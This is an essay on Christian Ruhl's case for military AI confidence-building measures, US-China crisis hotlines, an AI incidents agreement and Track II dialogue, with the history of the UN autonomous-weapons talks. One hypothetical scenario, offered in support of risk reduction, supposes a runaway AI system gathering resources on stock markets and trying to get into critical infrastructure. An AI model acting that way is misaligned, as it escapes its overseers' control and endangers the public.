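# Christian Ruhl's case for military AI confidence-building measures and Track II dialogue

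## The 2022 case for confidence-building measures instead of a weapons ban

Christian Ruhl is a researcher and grantmaker who works on global catastrophic risks, events that could kill a large share of humanity. From 2022 he argued that donors worried about military artificial intelligence (AI) should fund modest agreements and conversations between rival powers. He thought this was a better use of their money than campaigning for a treaty to ban autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

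Ruhl took two master's degrees at Cambridge, with dissertations on early modern submarines and Cold War nuclear strategy. He then managed a research programme on global order at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs think tank. He joined Founders Pledge in November 2021, according to his profile there. He started as a researcher and later led its work on global catastrophic risks. In June 2025 he moved to Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team, according to his staff page there.

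Founders Pledge is a nonprofit whose members, mostly technology entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of what they earn from their companies. Its researchers advise them on where to give. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which Ruhl managed, pools money from members and outside donors and makes grants, particularly to prevent war between great powers.

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary step that rivals take to prevent war by mistake, such as notifying each other of exercises or accidents. Diplomats classify the talks that might lead to such steps by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments, Track II talks are unofficial ones between experts and former officials, and Track 1.5 talks mix serving officials with unofficial participants.

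### How military AI could lead to a larger war

Ruhl set out his argument in Founders Pledge's guide for donors, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. He presented it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited money, on 19 May 2022 in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl, 2022).

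Ruhl writes about early-warning systems and software that advises commanders as well as "killer robots". He focuses on strategic risk, the danger that military AI makes great-power or nuclear war more likely, rather than on harm to civilians in a given battle. He calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" because they could raise the odds of a catastrophic war even if they did not kill on that scale themselves. He names four sources of danger: faster decisions, automation bias, complexity that causes accidents, and military competition over AI. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had covered much of the same material in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Most of the explanation of how each danger could lead to war comes from their paper.

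If one side's machines act faster than people can follow, for example, the other side feels pressure to hand its own decisions to machines, even if it would rather not and the machines decide badly. A mistaken shot or a border skirmish could then escalate into a major conflict before any political leader hears of it, and the fighting would be harder to stop. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre compares this to stock-market flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another within milliseconds, and asks whether a "flash war" could start the same way.

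Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. It matters most in early warning of nuclear attack. Machine learning needs many examples to learn from, and nobody has a large data set of nuclear attacks. A warning system built on it would therefore be least reliable at recognising a nuclear attack, while the officer at the screen would be inclined to believe it. Older warning systems without AI have already given false alarms.

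The argument about complexity starts from brittleness, which is what Horowitz and Scharre call it when a system that performs well in testing fails abruptly as conditions change. A naval captain can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that no AI system could. Language models have since made that claim much weaker, though the software on a patrol drone may be nothing like a frontier model. Their other point about complexity has held up better. When an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, that country cannot tell whether a government ordered the attack, a commander misjudged the software, or the software malfunctioned, but it still has to choose a response. If the system has lost its communications link, its owners cannot prove their good faith by calling it back.

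Competition makes the other three worse. It is a security dilemma, in which each state's defensive steps look threatening to the other and both end up less secure. A military that fears its rival will field a system first has reason to cut its own testing short, which gives the rival reason to do the same. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that similar pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. Ruhl also worries that, in the longer term, military rivalry over AI will damage efforts to make far more capable systems safe.

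In 2022 these mechanisms were plausible but mostly undemonstrated. Horowitz and Scharre thought talk of an AI arms race overblown, and they acknowledged that AI could also reduce the risk of miscalculation, since better intelligence analysis might make military strength easier to judge. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, written four years later by its research director, Matt Lerner, revisits some of Ruhl's evidence. The 2022 report cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus on whether an autonomous assassination would take place by 2025, and none did. It also cited an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that AI could push the cost of killing a person in armed conflict below $400. Lerner puts the figure for Ukraine's drones at around $1,000 and counts that as close. This evidence is about how cheaply and precisely machines can kill, which matters more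 for assassination and the battlefield than for nuclear war. Lerner also suggests that the report's prediction of dangerously fast, AI-driven decisions may already have come true in American operations against Iran. That is closer to the strategic claim, but it would only be evidence of speed, and it remains an inference that speed would lead to unwanted escalation between great powers.

### From neglect to a recommendation

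Ruhl was writing for donors, so he also had to show that their money would make a difference. He gives three reasons for calling the field neglected. The largest organisations working on autonomous weapons concentrate on humanitarian harm. Too few researchers study automation bias or strategic stability, and those who do have little funding. And the remedy with the most advocates, a treaty, is not the most tractable, so extra effort on it produces less progress than it could elsewhere.

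The point about the treaty is more about the choice of remedy than about neglect, since a cause can get plenty of attention and still pursue a poor remedy. The argument that follows depends mostly on this point. Without it, a donor could accept everything Ruhl says about strategic risk and still give to the treaty campaign, which might also reduce that risk.

From this, Ruhl draws two rules for donors. They should focus on strategic risks, including the effects of autonomous systems on nuclear stability, and on the states most likely to build and use these systems, perhaps starting with talks between two of them, instead of trying to include every country. The second rule follows from the fact that only a handful of governments could start a great-power war, and an agreement among a hundred others would not restrain them. Ruhl concludes that donors should fund research on strategic risks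 and work on CBMs, which he says "have a track record of regulating militarily-useful technologies".

### What the measures would be, and what they cost

That track record begins in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies, gave them ways to signal the presence of submarines and the movements of ships, and set up regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre report that observers credit the agreement with reducing the risk of accidental escalation. They call the results outside the Cold War mixed. India and China fought in 2020 despite several border agreements, although both sides mostly kept earlier promises not to use firearms, which probably limited deaths.

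Horowitz and Scharre list many possible confidence-building measures for military AI, as ideas to examine rather than a programme. The most modest is Track II meetings between academics, which were already under way. These meetings commit no government to anything, which makes them safe but limits what they can achieve. Governments could also publish how they test military AI, or agree on common testing standards. If that works, however, a rival's weapons become more reliable, so each state has to decide whether it would rather face an adversary whose systems work or one whose systems have accidents. States could mark autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals, but this helps only if no state gains by using the marks deceptively. They could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, but the areas that most need such a rule are those with disputed ownership, where staying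 out can look like giving up a claim.

One of the proposals for nuclear weapons is a shared promise that a human will control every launch decision, which would rule out a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if the leadership dies. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a government that fears a strike on its leaders might feel safer with automatic retaliation, and might be tempted to strike first without it. They also expect that most states would sign only if the promise already matched their practice, so cheating would do less harm but the promise would also achieve less.

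### Two uncrewed vessels meet at sea

The most developed of the proposed measures is an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 accord. Founders Pledge said the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund might support it, both to reduce near-term danger and to provide a focal point for longer-term AI governance.

Suppose one state sends an uncrewed patrol boat into waters that a second state also claims, programmed to hold course and treat any close approach as a threat. The second state has programmed its own uncrewed boat to shadow intruders at short range. Each program is sensible on its own, but together they lead to a collision or a shot, with nobody on board either boat to slow down, hail the other, or back off. The second government then has to work out whether the first intended the incident.

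Under an incidents agreement, the first state would have told the second beforehand that an autonomous vessel would be operating in the area. Both boats would follow published rules on how close they may come and which one gives way. They might also adopt what Horowitz and Scharre call a "shoot-second posture", under which neither fires unless fired upon. If something still went wrong, naval officers could ask about it through an agreed channel, possibly a hotline. Regular consultations would let them correct rules that did not work.

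This design avoids the worst problem of verification, which is that no state will let a rival inspect the code in its weapons. Anyone with a radar can see whether a boat kept its distance. The rules would also be partly self-enforcing, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, because neither party wants a crash. There was some Chinese interest too. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, called for US-China CBMs that would cover military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

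The case for these measures assumes that both sides want to avoid accidents. A state that wants another's vessels to leave may benefit from making encounters frightening. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but the incidents continued. Autonomy could make this worse, because a government could blame a deliberate close pass on faulty software. Rules for encounters also last only while following them carries little disadvantage. Horowitz and Scharre cite the First World War, when the customary rules for stopping merchant ships broke down because a submarine that surfaced to obey them exposed itself to attack.

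CNAS returned to the problem with Tom Shugart's study of uncrewed air and sea systems in the Indo-Pacific (CNAS 2024). Shugart found promise in verifiable measures built on existing maritime and air safety rules, and recommended amending US-China agreements. He also concluded from the history that successful CBMs "have been rare in practice". Although he favours the approach, his conclusion is much less encouraging than Ruhl's "track record". The 1972 agreement looks like a strong example, but perhaps an unusual one.

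### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a ban can argue from the dangers Ruhl himself lists. If the danger is that the weapons fight too fast and that competition drives states to field them untested, rules of conduct for encounters don't remove it, because both sides keep the weapons and keep competing. A ban, if it held, would remove the pressure to compete.

Some of the ban's supporters have also raised concerns beyond humanitarian harm. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, gathered a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons from AI companies and researchers. Ryan Gariepy, a robotics founder who backed the pledge, warned that "No nation will be safe, no matter how powerful." Other opponents of these weapons argue that the cheap, scalable kinds amount to weapons of mass destruction, and that the added risk of a great-power war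 far outweighs any soldiers' lives the weapons might save. No CBM addresses the moral claim that people should not hand a machine the decision to kill. A treaty can also begin without every country's support, as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did without the United States, Russia or China.

Ruhl's reply rests on tractability and on his rule about key states. A treaty that the leading military powers refuse to join does little about war between them, even if it helps civilians elsewhere. The difficulty of verifying a ban strengthens his reply, since the difference between an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may lie entirely in software. Political conditions also make CBMs easier to agree on than a treaty. Lawfare links their return to a period in which states hesitate to sign binding agreements or abandon those they have, and notes that non-binding measures do not need congressional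 approval in the United States. In a paper on CBMs, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR 2023) went further, calling a blanket ban on AI technologies "both unfeasible and unrealistic". This gives Ruhl only limited support, because few campaigners want to ban AI technologies as such.

Mistrust between the key states hurts both CBMs and a ban. Publishing principles for ethical AI is one of the CBMs on the CNAS menu, but Foreign Policy (2022) reported in the same spring Ruhl published that Chinese observers took the Pentagon's principles as a bad-faith way around the UN talks. American observers doubted that China was serious about those talks, because it wanted to ban only weapons that both kill indiscriminately and can't be recalled after launch.

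### The UN talks, 2024–2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) counts 128 states parties. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts spent thirty days working under a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result" in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures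 to reduce risk.

Human Rights Watch (2026) thought the text was good enough to start negotiations but badly weakened, and named Russia and the United States among the states that had weakened it. The final version no longer mentioned ethics, the design and development of weapons, or whether a system is predictable or reliable. Dropping predictability and reliability was a serious loss for anyone worried about accidents between great powers. By the organisation's count, 76 states now wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, including 70 of the convention's voting parties, a majority of them. Russia told the September session that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

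In October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The convention's Review Conference took up the question in Geneva from 16 November. Halfway through the week, the campaign's count of supporting states had risen to 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), an account sympathetic to the treaty, follows the drafts through the last night. At around two on Saturday morning, the text would still have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its legal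 force open. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Ruhl's 2022 judgement about tractability has held up well. More than four years later, the treaty has far more declared supporters than it needs for a majority, but two of the states that matter most to his argument worked against it. This is weaker support for his alternative, because Russia and the United States would have to agree to many of the CBMs as well, and a government that will not accept the word "negotiate" may also be reluctant to announce where its autonomous boats are going. Treaty supporters can also fairly blame the consensus rule more than the idea of a treaty, and Løvold expects them to take their effort to another forum. Ruhl's second rule would still apply there, since a treaty without the main military powers might protect many people but leave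 the danger of war between those powers about the same.

Recent work on CBMs for military AI still consists largely of proposals, and it increasingly focuses on the United States and China. Brookings distinguishes measures that make an AI-driven crisis between the two countries less likely from measures that limit the damage once one has begun. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) urges the two presidents to agree on steps that prevent accidents "without putting unrealistic constraints on military-technological innovation". It cites as a precedent the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, will make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had proposed a similar promise three years earlier, but warned that states would mostly sign it when it required no change from them.

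## Hotlines and the proposal for a US-China AI incidents line, 2023–2024

A hotline is a standing direct communication link between governments or militaries for use in a crisis. Hotlines are the oldest item in the track record Ruhl relied on in 2022, but when he looked at them more closely, he found little evidence that they work. His study, *Call Me, Maybe?*, is a "shallow investigation", Founders Pledge's term for a quick first look at a subject. Founders Pledge lists the research among its work for 2023, but Ruhl seems to have done much of it in 2022, since he counts 59 years from the first hotline in 1963.

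In June 2024 he nevertheless proposed that the United States and China agree to use a hotline for AI incidents, meaning malfunctions, losses of control, thefts or misuses of AI systems serious enough for one state to need to tell another.

### What a hotline is for

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages arrived many hours late, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger and hoped he would deliver them promptly. Khrushchev once replied over Radio Moscow because it was quicker. The hotline that opened in August 1963 used teletype, not the popularly imagined red telephone, because officials thought live speech was too prone to translation errors and angry exchanges.

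Ruhl describes three uses for such a link. Leaders can use it to manage a crisis before any fighting, for instance by explaining an accident. Once a war has begun, they can use it to limit the fighting, by telling the enemy that an attack has a narrow aim and that no larger attack will follow, or to end the war by proposing terms.

Ruhl's argument about war comes from Thomas Schelling, the strategist who suggested a US-Soviet link in 1958. Schelling called it tacit bargaining when two sides cannot talk and each has to guess where the other will stop. They may still settle on a limit, but it has to be one that stands out to both of them, such as a border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. If two nuclear powers have already crossed that line, each has destroyed two of the other's bases, and both want to stop, nothing marks out two bases as the limit rather than three or six.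 The next limit that both would recognise may be the destruction of cities. If they can talk, they can agree to stop at midnight, at two bases each, although neither could have guessed that the other would accept this.

### Little evidence, and an unanswered phone

No government has published a full list of the times it used a hotline. The best record comes from the Six Day War of 1967, because all the messages between Washington and Moscow are now public. Ruhl classified 85.7% of them as crisis management, 4.8% as threats or escalation, and 9.5% as mixed or unclear. Those percentages match 18, 1 and 2 messages out of 21, a small sample from a single war. The classification covers only what the leaders were trying to do, and historians disagree about what they achieved. Desmond Ball thought a tense exchange on 10 June might have prevented a confrontation, while Steven Miller thought the hotline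 made the crisis worse at that moment.

Nobody can rerun the 1967 crisis without the hotline to see whether it made a difference. Comparing countries with and without hotlines does not help much either, because two governments whose relations are improving may install a hotline and also resolve their disputes peacefully, without the hotline being the cause. In some crises, an existing line apparently went unused, as in 1983, when Soviet officials mistook a NATO exercise for preparations to attack, and in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Ruhl found one case that looked like a clear success, a Soviet warning in 1984 about a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg, but the story appears to come from a British tabloid.

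The United States and China have two publicly known crisis links, the Beijing-Washington hotline between their leaders, set up in 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) between their militaries, opened in 2008. Ruhl's main example of their weakness is the Hainan incident of April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane. The plane made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, where China detained the crew. Michael Green, who worked on Asia at the White House, recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that President Bush tried and failed 12 times to reach Jiang Zemin. Pacific Forum (2022) says the silence lasted 24 hours, while Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, remembered more than 12. In her account, quoted by the journalist Tim Marshall, she ended it by having Argentine officials take a phone to her Chinese counterpart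 at a barbecue.

The DTL did no better in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, within hours. Wei declined, and his ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) explains why the DTL is slower than the word "hotline" suggests. One side requests a joint call, and the other has at least 48 hours to respond, although senior officials may talk immediately if they wish. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. He said that when the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but no call followed.

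### Two thousand lives a year

With so little evidence from past crises, Ruhl's case for taking hotlines seriously rests mostly on nuclear war. In peacetime a leader who wants to talk has embassies and mobile phones. After nuclear explosions, a hotline might be the only way left to say that an attack was limited. The existing links might not survive that long. Their terminals are in capital cities, which are obvious targets, and cyberattacks or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could disable other parts. (A Finnish farmer cut the original US-Soviet cable in 1965 with a plough.)

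Ruhl illustrates what a sturdier link might be worth with a rough calculation. He supposes that a limited nuclear war would kill 1 million people and an all-out war 1 billion, that there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, and that one nuclear war in five would become all-out. He then supposes that a hotline able to survive the early fighting would lower the chance of escalation from 20% to 19.98%. The expected benefit is the chance of a war, times the reduction in the chance of escalation, times the deaths avoided:

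0.01 × (0.20 − 0.1998) × 1,000,000,000 = 2,000 lives a year.

The exact figure is 1,998, since a war that stays limited still kills a million people.

Ruhl's description of the assumption is ambiguous. Going from 20% to 19.98% means preventing one in every 1,000 of the escalations that would otherwise happen, which is one in every 5,000 nuclear wars. Elsewhere he writes of de-escalation in one of every 1,000 nuclear conflicts. That would lower the risk from 20% to 19.9%, and the answer would be five times larger:

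0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000 lives a year.

Ruhl offers the numbers only as an illustration, and nobody has data on how often a hotline would stop a nuclear war from escalating, so a factor of five hardly matters. His uncertainty about whether hotlines reduce the risk at all matters much more. Leaders may be more reluctant to escalate if they doubt that they could communicate during a war, and a reliable line would then remove a reason for caution. If it raised the chance of escalation from 20% to 20.02%, it would cause 2,000 deaths a year instead of preventing them. If the harm and the benefit were equally likely, the expected value would be zero. The calculation is therefore a good reason to find out whether hotlines work before building them.

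Ruhl advises donors to give new hotlines a low priority because the most dangerous pairs of rivals, including the United States and China, already have them, and because more hotlines of the current kind could spread the same weaknesses. He thinks making hotlines sturdier might be very valuable, but he would first find out whether they work and what political obstacles stop governments from using them.

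CATALINK is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes it as a new kind of hotline, with secure and verifiable communications between leaders. Ruhl judges its chances by looking at comparable efforts. The US-Soviet link, later the US-Russian one, had three publicly known upgrades in 59 years, or about a 1 in 20 chance each year. In one American programme for high-risk research, about a tenth of the grants produced the breakthrough they aimed at. Neither figure is much help in predicting whether nuclear powers would adopt a system designed by a think tank.

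Research would be cheaper than a large technical project, which might need $10 million. Ruhl estimates that a wargame with 100 to 200 players costs $25,000 to $50,000, so the same money could pay for 200 of them. Researchers could randomly give some teams a working hotline and others a broken one, and compare how often they escalate. Players may not behave like presidents, but the experiment would at least provide a comparison of similar crises with and without a working hotline, which the historical record lacks.

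Ruhl's first priority is to learn why China does not answer hotline calls, partly through Track II talks. Founders Pledge mentions both sturdier hotlines and Track II talks in its summary of the research, but does not give this order of priority.

### The two articles of June 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to reopen military communications and hold talks on AI. Their officials held the first AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Ruhl published two articles the following month on what governments should do.

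*Beijing is unavailable to take your call*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), dealt with repairing the existing hotlines between the United States and China. Ruhl argued that they were too slow to stop a crisis from escalating and unreliable in wartime. He wanted the two countries to agree on how to use hotlines, open a dedicated channel for faster messages, and work together to protect the hotline equipment.

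*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) takes up two of Ruhl's technical suggestions. The first is a text-only line, which would be easier to protect than voice or video and would give officials time to consult before they reply. The second is to let officials confirm that a message has arrived without formally answering it. This suits the Chinese system well, since a duty officer with no authority to discuss a crisis could still confirm receipt to Washington.

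In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published by Lawfare, Ruhl (2024) proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" for military and civilian AI, modeled on the 1963 hotline agreement and the 1971 US-Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement. The 1971 agreement set out some of what the two countries should tell each other, including news of accidents with nuclear weapons and warnings of planned missile launches. Ruhl's agreement would do something similar for AI, and the messages could go over a new line or the existing ones.

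He gives two scenarios. In one, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants to tell the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that it did not intend the system's behavior. In the other, China learns that an advanced AI system built by a company in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China calls Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to act.

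The scenarios require different things from a hotline. The drone message could be useful even without a reply, provided it reached someone in China who had authority over the local forces and believed it. An existing line with a receipt function might be enough. But the closest real case is discouraging. In 2016 a Chinese vessel seized an American uncrewed underwater vehicle in the South China Sea, and the two militaries apparently did not use the DTL, according to Pacific Forum. Freeman and McFarland report that the Chinese ship acknowledged American radio messages asking for the vehicle back and then ignored them.

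In the case of the runaway system, the two governments would need to talk directly and quickly. A procedure that allows 48 hours for a reply is too slow for that, and the indirect route that incoming messages take is unlikely to help. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Mishra interviewed for the CATALINK project in *China* (2024), said that a telecommunications office in the Chinese leadership's compound reportedly receives messages on the defence hotlines first and then decides which military body should get them. But neither Washington nor Beijing would have caused this emergency, so neither would have to admit fault or excuse the other's behaviour, and China would have more reason to talk than it did about the balloon.

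Ruhl's notification clauses cover more than accidents. He suggests that each country could tell the other about major AI training runs, the large computations that produce new models, or about the deployment of new military systems that use AI. He compares this with Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to notify the US government about some of their AI work and which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The missile warnings of 1971 are a weaker precedent than they seem, because a rival can see a missile launch on its own sensors, so a warning reveals little and is easy to check. A training run happens inside a data centre, so announcing it could reveal a lead or a weakness, and the other side would struggle to check whether the announcement was complete.

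### Is this the same advice?

Ruhl's 2023 advice to donors that new hotlines were a poor use of their money is mostly consistent with his 2024 recommendation that governments set one up. He allowed that existing lines could carry messages about AI, and *Call Me, Maybe?* had already mentioned AI incidents as a possible use for hotlines. A donor who funds a hotline project also can't spend that money on something else, while two governments that already operate a line can add a subject to it mainly by agreeing to do so. The faster channel proposed in the Bulletin is closer to the kind of project he had ranked low, but his map of connected countries did not show the gap left by a link that may take two days to produce a conversation.

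Ruhl's 2024 proposal is harder to reconcile with the order of steps he favored in 2023, when he wanted to understand China's silence before investing in better equipment. The value of the proposed agreement depends on China answering, and the silence was no better understood than it had been a year earlier. He was in a hurry because he thought AI was advancing too quickly for diplomats to take their time. Still, an unanswered AI line might do harm. If Washington sent a warning about a runaway drone and heard nothing, it could mistake the silence for hostility when the message was only waiting for a senior official.

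Ruhl calls the proposal politically tractable because experts in both countries had supported similar measures, including ones based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Expert support is weak evidence of what a government will accept. In the same month, Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* that American officials had complained that China had given no "substantive response" to three proposals for reducing strategic risk. However, China was willing to talk about AI and had just done so in Geneva.

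### Seatbelts for speeders

The main objection to Ruhl's proposal is that Beijing may think hotlines encourage the behaviour that causes crises. Freeman and McFarland describe this view as "seatbelts for speeders". On this view, if American commanders know they can call after a collision, they may fly closer to China and sail near it more often. Chinese officials have made a related complaint in public. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) quotes a Defence Ministry spokesperson, Tan Kefei, who said that Washington should not claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific".

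The reasoning holds if a hotline would lead the United States to increase encounters enough to outweigh the lower risk of each one. If a hotline made each encounter 10% less likely to escalate, the number of encounters would have to rise by more than about 11% for the total risk to go up. But there is little sign that American patrols depend on whether China answers the phone. Green told The Christian Science Monitor that Beijing does not want to make it easier for Washington to do "what we are already doing", such as flying patrols over the South China Sea. Those patrols continued through two decades of unreliable hotlines.

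Beijing might still refuse because it expects to gain from American uncertainty. Green thinks Beijing wants the Americans "to be anxious and nervous", and Freeman and McFarland find that some Chinese strategists treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thinks officials stay silent because they fear blame and do not want to take bad news to their superiors, not as a tactic.

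The disagreement affects whether Ruhl's remedies would work. Text messages and automatic receipts could help if Cha is right, because they require less of a frightened official. But if Green is right, better equipment will change little, since leaders who benefit from silence can order their staff not to use it. Both explanations may be partly true. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that Chinese defence scholars fear hotlines embolden adversaries, but that Beijing also sees benefits in them, including safety and a chance to signal its intentions.

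Ruhl acknowledges in Lawfare that China has a history of ignoring hotlines, but argues that this may be an even stronger reason to work on them. He says the United States and China need a shared culture of crisis communication like the one the United States and the Soviet Union developed after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The comparison is awkward because a near-catastrophe produced that culture, and Ruhl hopes Washington and Beijing can develop one without such a crisis. Sedney's story of the holiday greetings shows that routine contact alone has not been enough.

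Those greetings required nothing of the person who answered, however, and China did take an American call during the war scare of 2020, when it feared an attack and wanted to know what Washington intended. An AI line might be more likely to become a habit if it regularly carried information that Beijing wanted, such as notice of new American autonomous systems near its coast. The notification clauses, probably the hardest part of Ruhl's agreement to negotiate, would then be the part most likely to get Beijing to answer. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but they have managed to agree on opening channels before.

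## How unofficial dialogue is meant to work when official talks stall

Ruhl suggested using Track II talks to ask Chinese experts why China leaves hotline calls unanswered. Founders Pledge already paid for such talks, but he thought supporters of Track II explained it badly, because they spoke of "building trust" and "finding common ground" without saying how a conversation between professors would change what a government did.

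Ruhl tried to supply the missing steps with *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a Founders Pledge report he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 July 2024. A theory of change is a funder's account of the steps by which a grant should produce its result. Ruhl sets out seven theories for Track II, and says he is describing how it could work, not making a definitive case that it does. The short version on the Founders Pledge website, *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, calls the dialogues "a promising philanthropic bet" and omits his statement that the full report only partly validates the theories.

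### From the meeting room to a government decision

In Ruhl's model, thousands of people in a large government shape policy by assessing threats, drafting plans and carrying them out, and they also talk to outsiders. A retired general who attends a dialogue in Beijing may brief former colleagues afterwards. An intelligence analyst can compare what the general heard with satellite images or data on the computer chip trade. The analyst's assessment then goes to policymakers, and the rival government reacts to their decisions. Participants can also bring ideas from the dialogue into government themselves by taking jobs there later.

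Unofficial dialogue depends on policy transfer, the movement of ideas or information from the dialogue to people who make government decisions. Ruhl sees little difference in practice between Track II and Track 1.5 because both sides expect to report to their governments even when no officials attend. Chinese participants also need the Communist Party's permission to take part.

Ruhl first argues that unofficial dialogue can have influence by sharing information and building trust, which he thinks can interrupt a security dilemma. His example is Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States renounced biological weapons under Nixon, but Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected a trick and expanded their own programme. Ruhl suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this. But his main source, Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme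 before he defected, gives reason to doubt it. Alibek wrote that even without concrete evidence of American offensive work, "there could be no doubt that such work continued". People who take a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment may not believe a visiting scientist either.

Ruhl describes trust in Bayesian terms, where it affects both people's prior beliefs and how much new information changes them. Suppose an American analyst thinks it equally likely that Beijing would or would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Chinese delegates then say it would not, as some did at unofficial talks that Reuters reported in 2024. If the analyst thinks they are twice as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the analyst's probability that it is true rises from one half to two thirds. If the analyst thinks they would say it in either case, the probability stays at one half.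 Delegates also reveal things unintentionally, through who attends, who defers to whom, and who frowns at a proposal. Trust can also fall, which Ruhl considers useful if the other side is dishonest.

Dialogue can also do work that officials lack the time or expertise to do. Ruhl calls this a "diplomatic subsidy", after a theory that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing part of their work. Experts might settle how existing rules of the sea apply to uncrewed ships, or draft a CBM for diplomats to refine. Over several years they may form a community that understands both the technology and the rival government, and some may later fill gaps in their own governments. Once official talks start, the same people can float a "trial balloon", an idea that officials want to test on the other side without risking an embarrassing refusal.

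Unofficial dialogue is most useful to governments that want an agreement, because it helps sympathetic officials get more done but does not win over unsympathetic ones.

### When officials stop talking

Ruhl argues that Track II dialogue is a hedge against governments losing interest in cooperation. He imagines official and unofficial talks on a dangerous technology progressing well in the two years before an American election. The president then loses to a successor who has no interest in cooperating with rivals. The technology keeps advancing, and the unofficial dialogue continues, perhaps with some of the political appointees who have just lost their jobs. When the presidency changes hands again four years later, diplomats can build on what the dialogue has kept or added. Ruhl compares this to a shadow cabinet, the opposition team that prepares to take office in some parliamentary systems.

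The example makes a convincing case that unofficial dialogue can preserve people and knowledge that are easily lost when an administration leaves. It is less convincing about the substance of an AI agreement, because a draft left unused for four years may describe systems that nobody builds any more. Unofficial dialogue is also a better hedge against a policy change in Washington than in Beijing. American experts can keep meeting when their president disapproves, but Chinese experts stop attending if the Communist Party withdraws its permission.

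A new president may also see a dialogue full of the last president's appointees as a rival foreign policy. Ruhl notes that the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised negotiations a crime, and he tells organisers to be very clear that they do not speak for the government. He thinks some dialogues lean slightly liberal and recommends including people from the right, partly because Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate. An administration might still make dialogue with China difficult, though he hopes sympathetic people inside it would make this less likely.

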